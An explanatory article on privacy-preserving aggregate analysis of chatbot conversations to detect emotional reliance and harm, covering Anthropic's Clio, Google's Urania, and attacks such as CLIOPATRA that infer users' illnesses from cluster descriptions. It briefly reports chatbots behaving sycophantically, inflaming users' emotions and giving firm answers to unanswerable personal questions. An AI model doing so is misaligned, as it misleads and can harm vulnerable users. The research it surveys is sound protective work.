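# Detecting Emotional Use and Harm in Chatbot Conversations Through Privacy-Preserving Aggregate Analysis

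## Why companies analyse private conversations with chatbots

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to answer questions, write code and draft letters. Some also talk to them about loneliness, love, grief or fear. Researchers call this affective use, which means using a chatbot for emotional or psychological needs, such as relationship advice, counselling or company. The companies that run the chatbots keep these conversations, and since late 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies that describe large numbers of them together. Such aggregate analysis reports only totals, rates or group descriptions, not individual conversations.

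Gawel (2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*) reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress had done so. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. A failure that affects one in ten thousand of them each week would affect about 90,000 people. Lawsuits and press reports have already linked some deaths to long conversations with chatbots.

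The text of private chatbot conversations is the most direct evidence of what happens in them, but almost nobody can read it. Companies can also keep summary figures private. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) relayed a New York Times report on an internal OpenAI document, which found that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, almost half of them about conflicts with other people. According to the document, an OpenAI team had found that the chatbot could inflame users' emotions and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will love the user again. OpenAI had not published the document, and the public has the 15% figure only because an employee gave it to the newspaper. The figure does not show how many users it represents or what they did after the conversations.

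### Who can read the conversations

A production chat log is the stored record of conversations between real users and a deployed chatbot. Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* describes a study of privacy policies which found that six leading US companies already feed user inputs back into their models, and that only some let users opt out. Machines therefore process the text routinely, but it lacks human readers, especially outside the company.

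Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes two options for outside researchers. They can rely on analyses that companies publish, which often answer the companies' questions rather than the researchers', or they can use public datasets, which lean towards casual use. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* reports an objection to the first option from the Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel, who says no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations from 5,000 consenting users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their rights under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to obtain and donate their ChatGPT histories, about 825,000 interactions in all.

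Collections like these let researchers read what people actually wrote, but they are small for studying rare harm. A condition that affects one user in a thousand would probably be absent from a group of 300, and a group of 5,000 would contain about five cases (if volunteers were typical of all users, which is doubtful). *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) works around the scarcity of data by having simulated users, built to represent groups at risk, talk to companion apps. This method can show how an app responds to a message of distress, but not how many real people send one.

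Companies face different obstacles to reading their users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's analysis tool of that name, first cites privacy, since users confide personal and business secrets. Reviewers would also face repetitive work and sometimes distressing material. Competitors could learn about a company's customers from whatever it releases, and with millions of messages a day, no team could read more than a small fraction. A small number of authorised Anthropic staff may read conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking its usage rules. But a lonely user who has come to prefer Claude to friends has usually broken no rule, so those staff would have no reason to read that user's conversations.

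### The published studies and the motives behind them

Six publications supply most of the evidence from inside the two companies.

- December 2024: Tamkin and colleagues introduce Clio, which groups Claude conversations by meaning and describes each group.
- March 2025: OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint post with the MIT Media Lab, pairs an automated analysis of ChatGPT logs with a randomised trial.
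- June 2025: Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examines affective use among adults on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude.
- October 2025: OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers signs of psychosis or mania, of suicidal intent and of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.
- January 2026: Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, study disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.
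- April 2026: Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines requests for advice on personal decisions and the quality of Claude's replies.

Companies analyse private conversations partly for safety. Before releasing a model, they test it for problems their staff have thought of, and Tamkin and colleagues argue that other problems turn up in real use. Companies also use the results to train and check their models. In the April 2026 study, Anthropic looked for the situations in which Claude was most prone to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts warrant. Its researchers then used those patterns to create artificial conversations about relationships, which they used to train two new models. OpenAI used estimates from live traffic to check whether an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced poor responses to people in distress.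 Companies also have a commercial motive. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which the company calls the largest study of consumer use of the product, presents its findings as evidence of economic value.

These motives don't make the numbers wrong, but they do mean that the company ordinarily picks the question, writes the definition and decides what to publish, while outsiders cannot repeat the count. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups received categories and percentages but no conversations. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that Anthropic strongly suspected a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions in the Oxford results, and withdrew everything that came from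 that question. The Oxford group could not check that suspicion against the conversations.

### Classifiers, embeddings and clusters

Language models made studies of private chatbot conversations practical because they can cheaply label and summarise text that no employee reads. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at about $49.

A classifier, in this work, is a language model prompted to label a message or conversation. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the full paper behind the March 2025 post, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) described 25 classifiers they had built and printed the prompt for one, "Pet Name". With this prompt, the model labels whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", answering yes, no or unsure. The prompt marks the one message to label and includes earlier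 messages only as context. In the sample exchange, a user calls ChatGPT a best friend and ChatGPT replies "Neat!", so the correct label is no. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. They kept the labels and did not store the text for the study.

A label like this is a facet, which is any attribute that analysts extract from a conversation. The number of messages and a one-sentence summary of the topic are also facets. Analysts can easily tally labels and numbers, but they need embeddings to tally a million differently worded sentences.

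An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, just as neighbouring cafés have similar map coordinates. A good embedding model places "My wife and I keep fighting" and "constant rows with my husband" close together, even though they share hardly any words.

Clustering then groups conversations whose embeddings are close together, without naming the groups in advance. Clio uses a standard method called k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A language model writes a title and a short description for each cluster. In ordinary research runs, analysts see a cluster only if it passes the aggregation threshold, a minimum number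 of accounts and conversations.

### How good is a count?

Prevalence is the share of conversations, messages or users that have a given property in a given period. One person in crisis may send two messages or two hundred, so the share of messages can be quite different from the share of users in the same week.

Three further measures describe how well a classifier works. Consider a classifier that detects emotional reliance, which is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that truly show reliance. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all conversations showing reliance that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of conversations without reliance that it does not flag. High recall or high precision alone does not make a classifier useful, because it would have perfect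 recall if it flagged every conversation, and perfect precision if it flagged a single blatant case and missed nearly all the others.

Specificity is especially important when the property is rare, because ordinary conversations vastly outnumber relevant ones, and even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged conversations are false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms to achieve useful recall.

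All three measures also require knowing the right answer for each conversation, which normally means that a person has read it. Privacy rules forbid people from reading most of the log, so Anthropic tested its method for identifying affective conversations on chats that users had agreed to share as feedback. This is a sensible substitute, but people who send feedback may write differently from those who never do, and the classifier's precision may differ between the two groups.

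### Counting and discovery

Analysts can use a classifier to count conversations of a kind they have already defined, and clustering to find kinds they had not thought to define.

Estimates of how often people use chatbots for personal matters depend heavily on how that use is defined. Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective in its 2025 study and roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance in 2026, while OpenAI's internal figure for life advice was 15%. These figures cover different products, dates and kinds of use, so they should not be read as one rising trend. For example, a person who asks what to do about credit card debt is seeking personal guidance but may have no emotional need.

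Companies can also analyse conversations to discover uses and problems they have not defined in advance. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) compares its tool, also called Clio, to Google Trends, which reports what people search for in general and not what any one person typed. In one case, Clio grouped many similar requests for search-engine keywords from different accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster led staff to a network of automated accounts that produced spam. Using clusters, staff also found mistakes in the company's existing safety classifiers, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, an error that probably no one would have thought to define a category for.

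Clusters, however, are unreliable for counting conversations. Anthropic warned its outside partners that two runs on the same data produce different groupings. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about a tenth of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. The cluster descriptions tend to overstate harm, because the prompts used to generate them favour clear statements of harm. This raises recall but lowers precision, so a reply that merely agrees with the user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises using classifiers to measure prevalence and clusters to see what each category contains. A large cluster about loneliness is therefore a reason to define the category and count it with a classifier, rather than to treat the cluster's size as a rate.

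Sharma and colleagues had a model rate the severity of several kinds of disempowerment potential in 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure how often each occurred. They then clustered descriptions of the behaviour to find patterns that could explain the ratings. One cluster described users who repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest. Before these steps, a classifier that needed little compute discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, so any kind of harm it failed to recognise would be missing from the clusters.

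Rare emotional harm is hard to detect with either method. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviours, because it finds only patterns that many conversations share, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A classifier can search for a rare case if someone has described it beforehand and false alarms do not far outnumber real cases. Both methods are also limited to what is in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed a person's mind or whom that person would have asked instead.

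Aggregate analysis can most easily show that some conversations contain signs of rare emotional harm. Estimating how many people it affects is much harder, because the estimate depends on how harm is defined, the unit of analysis and the classifier's errors. The logs may contain no evidence of whether the chatbot made anyone worse off.

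## How conversations become summaries and clusters

Clio works in stages, each producing a shorter description of the conversation than the last. Tamkin and colleagues published the prompts and most of the settings in their 2024 paper, so readers can follow one conversation through every stage. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a new name for the tool, Anthropic Insights, but still refers readers to that paper for details.

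In an invented conversation, a nurse who moved to Leeds eight months ago asks Claude late one evening how to make friends in a new city. Claude suggests a climbing club and a choir. The nurse mentions that an old friend, Priya, has stopped answering messages, and later says that talking to Claude is easier than talking to people. After about forty messages, the nurse wants to stay in and keep chatting, and asks for help with a text cancelling dinner with a colleague. Claude writes one. Someone who read the whole conversation might see early signs of emotional reliance.

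### From the chat to a summary

Clio starts with a sample of Claude's traffic, which Anthropic drew in two ways. One method picks whole conversations at random, so long and short ones have the same chance of selection. The other picks individual replies by Claude and keeps the latest sampled reply from each conversation, along with everything before it. The nurse's conversation contains about twenty replies, so the second method is far more likely to select it than a conversation with only one. But if the latest sampled reply is the fifth, Clio doesn't receive the later part about the dinner.

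Clio then extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. A program counts the turns, and a small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers questions about the content. One question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model must answer in English, in at most two sentences, without proper nouns such as the names of people or places. For the nurse's conversation, it might write that the user wants advice on making friends after moving to a new city.

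The summary leaves out Leeds and Priya by design. It probably also leaves out the remark about Claude being easier to talk to, because that is not a request, and it may leave out the text to the colleague, because that is a small part of a long exchange. The format allows some description of how a conversation went. One sample answer in the prompt mentions that fixing a dishwasher took several attempts. Summaries can also change the meaning slightly. In one of the paper's published examples, a user wanted a caption for a clip about video marketing, and the summary changed this to digital marketing.

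Other facets record some of what the summary omits. One is the number of turns, so an analyst could notice that conversations about making friends run unusually long. Clio can also have the model rate how concerning a conversation is, from 1 to 5. The prompt gives a heated but civil political debate as an example of a 2 and possible self-harm as an example of a 4. It has no example of someone withdrawing from other people, and the nurse's conversation could easily get a 1.

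Facet extraction accounts for nearly all of the cost because it is the only stage in which a model reads entire conversations. Of the estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, $45.00 went to facet extraction, $3.75 to naming the clusters and $0.06 to building the hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues assumed conversations of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and summaries of 100, so summarizing cuts the text by about nine tenths before clustering begins.

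### From the summary to a cluster and a map

The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 turns the summary into a list of 768 numbers. The model processes only the summary, so details left out of it cannot affect which cluster the nurse's conversation is assigned to.

K-means then assigns the summary to the nearest of *k* cluster centres. Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the dataset, sometimes to many thousands, and keeps the exact values secret because people running networks of accounts could use them to estimate how much activity would go unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues describe the types of conversation as a continuum rather than separate groups, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary. A few words in the summary could decide whether the nurse's conversation is grouped with those of people who have just moved or those of people who feel lonely.

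A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the cluster's title and description. To identify what distinguishes the cluster, it receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside it and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to its centre. The title can have at most ten words, and for clusters of requests it must be a command, such as "Give advice on making friends in a new city". In a cluster of several hundred conversations, the nurse's summary probably isn't among the 50, and even if it is, the title still has to fit most of the others. Analysts do not see clusters below the aggregation threshold separately. Anthropic merges some of them, so a released cluster may combine unrelated activities.

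Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the titles and descriptions, sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until few enough categories remain. If $n_l$ is the target number of clusters at level $l$, and there are $L$ levels in all, then

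$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, each level has a tenth as many clusters as the one below it, so the middle level has about 100.

The top categories can be very broad. Tamkin and colleagues traced several examples from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, through the hierarchy. A question about which everyday concepts are "epistemologically real" and a question about graphics-chip use during model training both fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". At that level, the nurse's conversation might appear only within a category for personal advice.

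Finally, a method called UMAP reduces each conversation's 768 numbers to two, which set its position on a flat map. Analysts can colour the map's clusters by language, growth or concern score. Flattening distorts some distances, but the map is only for browsing, and none of the paper's results depend on it.

### How the question shapes the groups

The summarisation question determines what the summaries contain, and so which conversations end up close together. In another invented example, a student has Claude check every paragraph of an essay, and has left a study group because Claude is kinder. In a third, a retired man wants help with his model railway software, and mentions that he now talks to Claude instead of phoning his son. Like the nurse, both are drifting away from other people. But if the question were about the user's overall request, the student's conversation would be in a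 cluster on essay feedback, the man's in one on programming and the nurse's in one on friendship. Each would look only slightly unusual in a large, ordinary group.

If the question were how the user compares Claude with the people in their life, the three summaries would be similar and k-means would probably group them together. An analyst can therefore use Clio to find a shared dynamic, but has to suspect it first. This narrows the claim that Clio finds "unknown unknowns". When the question is about topics, Clio can find topics nobody expected, but it is much less likely to find an unexpected way of relating to Claude. This limitation most affects the detection of rare harms.

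Questions about feelings or behaviour cause a different problem, because the model has to answer them for every conversation, even though most users never, for example, compare Claude with anyone. Given Anthropic's hypothetical facet about users' attitudes to running, Claude might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, since reading is stationary. A carelessly written question about loneliness could similarly lead the model to infer loneliness from chats about recipes. Anthropic recommends allowing an explicit answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

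For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out the requests for guidance. Keeping one conversation per user stops heavy users from dominating the results, but it also means that if someone came back every night for a month, the study would include only one of those nights.

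Small differences in how a question is worded also matter. Anthropic reports that its researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The three outside groups could not do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's less casual traffic.

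### What the accuracy tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand on real conversations, then tested the whole pipeline on artificial ones.

| Stage | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 conversations, half random and half flagged by safety systems | 96% accurate (93% of random, 98% of flagged) |
| Concern scores | The same 200 conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores |
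| Base clusters | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | 99% of titles accurate for random conversations, 96% for flagged; about 3% of conversations misplaced |
| Hierarchy | 1,094 assignments in 183 higher-level clusters | 97% of titles accurate |
| Whole pipeline, ordinary topics | 19,476 artificial chats on 20 topics in 15 languages | 94% in the correct topic |
| Whole pipeline, concerning topics | 19,488 artificial chats on 18 topics in 15 languages | 84% in the correct topic |

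The errors in the summaries came mainly from long conversations with several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. The nurse's conversation is also long and covers several topics, but nothing in it looks harmful in the way a request for a weapon does. The reviewers judged whether each summary accurately reflected the exchange, and they might well have passed one that mentioned the advice on friendship but skipped the remark about preferring Claude. The sample was also small. With 93 correct summaries out of 100 random conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

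To test the whole pipeline, the researchers chose broad topics such as financial planning. Claude divided these into narrower topics, wrote opening messages in various tones, lengths and languages, and continued the conversations. Clio summarised and clustered these conversations without help. The researchers then gave it the true list of topics and had it match each cluster to one of them, so the 94% figure does not measure whether Clio would have come up with the right categories itself.

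When Clio built its own categories from the same chats, Tamkin and colleagues found most of them sensible but some odd. For example, Clio put a large share of the questions about geopolitics into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The researchers attribute Clio's lower score on concerning topics partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the artificial chats worse, and partly to overlap between topics such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

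The summaries and clusters preserve the broad subject of a conversation well, with similar accuracy in Georgian (93%) and English (95%). But the researchers knew every topic in advance and spread the chats fairly evenly across them, so a typical topic had about 970 chats, or 5% of the total. A pattern that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would have appeared in only about two chats. The chats were probably also tidier than real ones, because Claude wrote each one to fit a single narrow topic, which removes the main source of error found in the hand review.

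A test closer to the nurse's case would scatter a few hundred conversations with the same kind of reliance across many different subjects, and count how many ended up in a cluster whose description mentioned it. Tamkin and colleagues report no such test. Anthropic now warns that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to facets about the topic of a conversation, and should not be cited to support clusters about users' emotions or the model's behaviour. This affects recent work such as the Oxford group's early results, which Anthropic reports link warmth from Claude with more positive feelings in users. The 2024 tests did not cover judgments about either the model's warmth or users' feelings.

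### Open versions of the pipeline

Anthropic has not released Clio's code, but others have built their own versions from the published description. *Kura*, an open-source library, also summarises conversations, clusters the summaries and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, but it replaces Clio's k-means clustering with a faster variant. Its developers intend it for companies that want to know what their customers struggle with, and advise against it for analysing the sentiment of individual conversations. A programming tutorial, *Using Language Models to make sense of Chat Data*, builds a simplified Clio with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in place of Claude.

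*Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer* (Phylliida, 2025) announced a version that runs on the user's own computer. Phylliida applied it to about 400,000 WildChat conversations, using a small open model, Qwen 3 8B. Because the conversations are already public, this version leaves them visible, so anyone can open a cluster and check whether its title fits the chats inside. Anthropic's analysts cannot do this in an ordinary research run.

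The most thorough comparison is *Urania*, from Google Research. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a reduced version of Clio, called Simple-Clio, with clusters averaging about 150 conversations. They then built a second version with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published result. This version adds random noise to the clustering and writes each cluster's summary from a short list of common keywords, not directly from the conversations.

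A language model compared the cluster summaries from both versions with the original conversations and scored how well the summaries described them. Both versions averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so in the model's judgment, the description of a whole group retains very little of a single conversation. Anthropic's reviewers were judging summaries of single conversations, so the 96% they found does not contradict this score.

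Stricter privacy also removed topics. Liu and colleagues treated the topics in Simple-Clio's summaries as the correct answer and measured how many the private version recovered. It recovered 91% with no noise, 72% with the weakest privacy setting, and 8% with the strictest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Between the weakest setting and the next one, topic coverage fell by 36%, while the number of summaries fell by only 11%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but they could not determine which ones from their evaluation.

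## What "privacy-preserving" means

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe their analyses of chatbot conversations as protecting privacy, but they mean different things by it. It can mean that no person reads the conversations, or that nothing in the results identifies anyone. Urania uses a stricter standard, differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the results. Privacy can also mean control over one's own information, in which case it matters whether users agreed to the analysis.

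A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model that scanned everyone's chats and listed the lonely users by name would expose those users, even though no person had read their conversations. People who donate their ChatGPT histories to researchers have consented, but strangers may then read every word.

### Keeping people away from the text

In a research run of Clio, Claude processes conversations in a restricted computing environment, and analysts outside it receive only cluster descriptions and counts. However, a small number of Anthropic employees may open conversations to enforce the company's rules or audit its safety systems, and reviewers read 200 conversations to check Clio's summaries. Access rules keep everyone else from reading conversations, but the company could change those rules.

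Google has built a system that relies on hardware as well. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes running a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the operator cannot inspect. Outsiders can check which computations the system performs. The accompanying paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), says that only aggregated and anonymised results leave the environment.

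For OpenAI's study of affective use, Phang and colleagues kept only classifier labels. A label such as "pet name: yes" cannot reveal a friend's name, as a written summary might. But the researchers linked the labels to internal user identifiers to follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and compare the labels with survey answers. Clio's research output does not show which conversations came from the same person. Records like OpenAI's could show that one account's chats suggested loneliness on 40 evenings out of 60, which is intimate information even with no text quoted. The same link lets researchers study dependence in individual people.

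### Clio's four layers

The nurse in the earlier example mentioned Leeds and a friend called Priya. Clio has four layers of protection to keep such details from analysts:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to omit private information.
2. The aggregation threshold removes small clusters. Without its minimum for accounts, one talkative person could fill a cluster alone.
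3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to omit private information.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues expect each layer to fail sometimes and rely on the others to catch the error. They acknowledge that this works less well if the layers fail together, for example if every model misses the same unusual nickname.

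To measure what gets through, they wrote a five-point scale and had a model, the privacy auditor, apply it.

| Score | Who the text could identify | Example, shortened or paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A request for help with a named person's CV |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | Someone among several thousand people | An invitation to visit the writer in Springfield, Ohio |
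| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | A question about lists and sets in Python |

Scores of 3 and above are acceptable, and a score of 1 or 2 means the text contains private information. The auditor scored material from 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

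Tamkin and colleagues also tested the auditor itself on 607 real cluster descriptions without private information and 630 similar descriptions to which models and people had added fictional private details. It classified 98% correctly. Its 2% error rate is larger than the 1.5% it reported for the summaries, so that figure is only a rough estimate. The finding of no failures among clusters may also rest on a small sample. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the paper assumes when estimating Clio's cost, there were only about 50 of them, and a true failure rate of up to about 6% could have produced no failures. Clio's fourth layer is also a model auditor, so the filter and the test could both miss the same kinds of private detail.

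The scale measures whether a text identifies someone, not how intimate it is, so "The user feels suicidal and has told nobody" would score 5. Anthropic does consider sensitivity in its 2026 rules for sharing data with outside researchers. It treats narrowing a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people as much more serious than doing the same with a cluster about swimming. Its staff also read every cluster description before sharing it.

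### Differential privacy and its cost

Tamkin and colleagues considered two formal guarantees and judged both difficult to apply because Clio produces rich written descriptions. K-anonymity requires every published record to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. This is easy to check in a table with columns for age and postcode, but free text has no fixed columns. Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise to numbers. A count of 412 can become 409 and still be useful, but there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a sentence.

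Liu and colleagues at Google objected that Clio's protection therefore depends on how well particular language models follow instructions, which could change with each new model. Their alternative, Urania, satisfies the standard definition of differential privacy. Let $x$ be a set of conversations and $x'$ the same set with one conversation added or removed. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every possible set of results $E$,

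$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

The formula means that adding or removing the nurse's conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the nurse's conversation is in the data. Ignoring $\delta$, the published results could raise that estimate to at most 51% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, but to 99% if it is 5. The formula limits how much can leak, and the actual leakage may be much lower.

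Besides adding noise to the clustering, Urania limits what each conversation can contribute to a description. A model picks at most five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania also adds noise to the keyword counts and the number of conversations in each cluster. If "Priya" is not on the list, no instruction or mistake can put the nurse's friend into the description.

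This protection contributes to the loss of topics described in the previous section. Adding up the budgets for the separate steps gives a total $\varepsilon$ of about 17 at the weakest privacy setting and 5 at the strictest, so even the strictest provides a loose ceiling. Much of the topic loss came from the noisy clustering, which placed some centres so far from the real conversations that their clusters were empty. An empty cluster can still pass the noisy size check, and Urania then describes it with random keywords. Topic coverage also depends on the keyword list. At the second-weakest setting, coverage was 46% with a list built from word statistics and 59% with one built by a language model.

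The descriptions also become vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio put the exchange under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Still, a model comparing the two kinds of description chose the private one in 62% to 70% of cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail. This loss would be serious for a study of emotional harm, because a cluster of conversations about no longer seeing friends could be described as being about lifestyle and communication.

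Larger datasets make strong guarantees more practical, because the noise needed to hide one conversation distorts the results less when there are millions. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. It kept the total $\varepsilon$ at or below 0.04 and still produced roughly 800 clusters, excluding any with fewer than 50 conversations. Differential privacy can therefore work on a company's real traffic. But the study covered common activities such as marketing and viral photo trends, and a small group of people in distress would be much harder to preserve in the results.

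Private methods that discover categories from the data can miss uncommon ones, because their counts fall below the privacy threshold. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model suggest missing categories from general knowledge. It then sorts the conversations into the combined list and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On WildChat, a model answered factual questions about the dataset an average of 12.7 percentage points more accurately with SHIP's tables than with the best earlier private method. A category such as "prefers the chatbot to friends" could enter the list this way, although noise could still obscure a very small count.

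Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. For someone with 40 conversations in the data, the limit on what can leak is based on 40 times the stated $\varepsilon$. Even if the stated $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, the total is 1.6, so an outsider who was 50% sure that the person is in the data could become up to 83% sure. The heaviest users would be the most exposed, and they are the people studies of emotional reliance most need to include.

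### Tests of leakage

Summaries that quote users are unsafe. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, they revealed at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings. Requiring 25 conversations per cluster and automatically deleting anything that looked like an identifier eliminated the leaks, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings, so they would probably do worse on real private details, such as a description of someone's unusual job. Clio's descriptions do not quote users, which removes the most obvious route for a leak.

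Liu and colleagues looked for subtler leaks in Simple-Clio and Urania. In each run, they gave a system 100 artificial conversations, sometimes including one about a sensitive health problem, and tried to tell from the summaries whether that conversation was included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.58 against Simple-Clio and 0.53 against Urania. With only 200 runs, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

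A more determined attack, described in *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), worked better. The paper ran a local copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with artificial medical chats, and simulated an outsider who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom and could add conversations to the data. With Claude models running the pipeline, the outsider correctly named the patient's illness in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% from guessing with the known facts alone. In another test, the outsider knew five symptoms and answered only when a cluster description revealed an illness. The outsider answered for 26% of patients when the data contained 1,000 conversations and for 2% when it contained 100,000, and the answers were correct.

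Even before any attack, Claude's summaries of single conversations retained the illness in 49% of the medical chats and the patient's gender in 53%. The attack recovered an illness from 163 of the clusters the auditor examined. The auditor approved all of them and gave more than half a 5. Its reasoning was often that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common facts. This is consistent with a scale based on identifying details, but someone who already knows a few facts about a person may need only one more.

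Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling period only after a study ends, so an attacker would not know when to add conversations or what the researchers were asking. The added conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic, then pass automated and human review. In 2026 Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to find private information in the clusters it was about to publish. The team could not identify any user, but did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially as a result.

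Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that Anthropic has itself reported malicious actors sending conversations in bulk. The disagreement is mainly about which attackers to plan for. The Imperial team used only published results, which are all that most people curious about a neighbour or a former partner would have. Annamalai and colleagues assumed an attacker who could also influence the data. The present risk to an ordinary user seems low, but it depends on sample size, secrecy and the summaries themselves. Differential privacy made the attack less successful even at a very weak setting ($\varepsilon$ = 25). At that setting, with Claude models, 48% of the illnesses the attacker named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio.

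### Safety runs

Only research runs use all of Clio's privacy layers. In safety runs, which look for misuse, Anthropic drops the aggregation thresholds and the cluster audit, and it can link results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that research runs never analyse a specific person's behaviour, and that only a small number of authorised staff can see results from safety runs.

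The safety version needs weaker privacy because a threshold could hide a single dangerous account, and staff must be able to identify an account to act against it. Tamkin and colleagues describe a cluster of sexually explicit role-play in which many accounts used the same complex prompt. Authorised staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone because of a Clio cluster, and generally does not remove an account for one explicit conversation.

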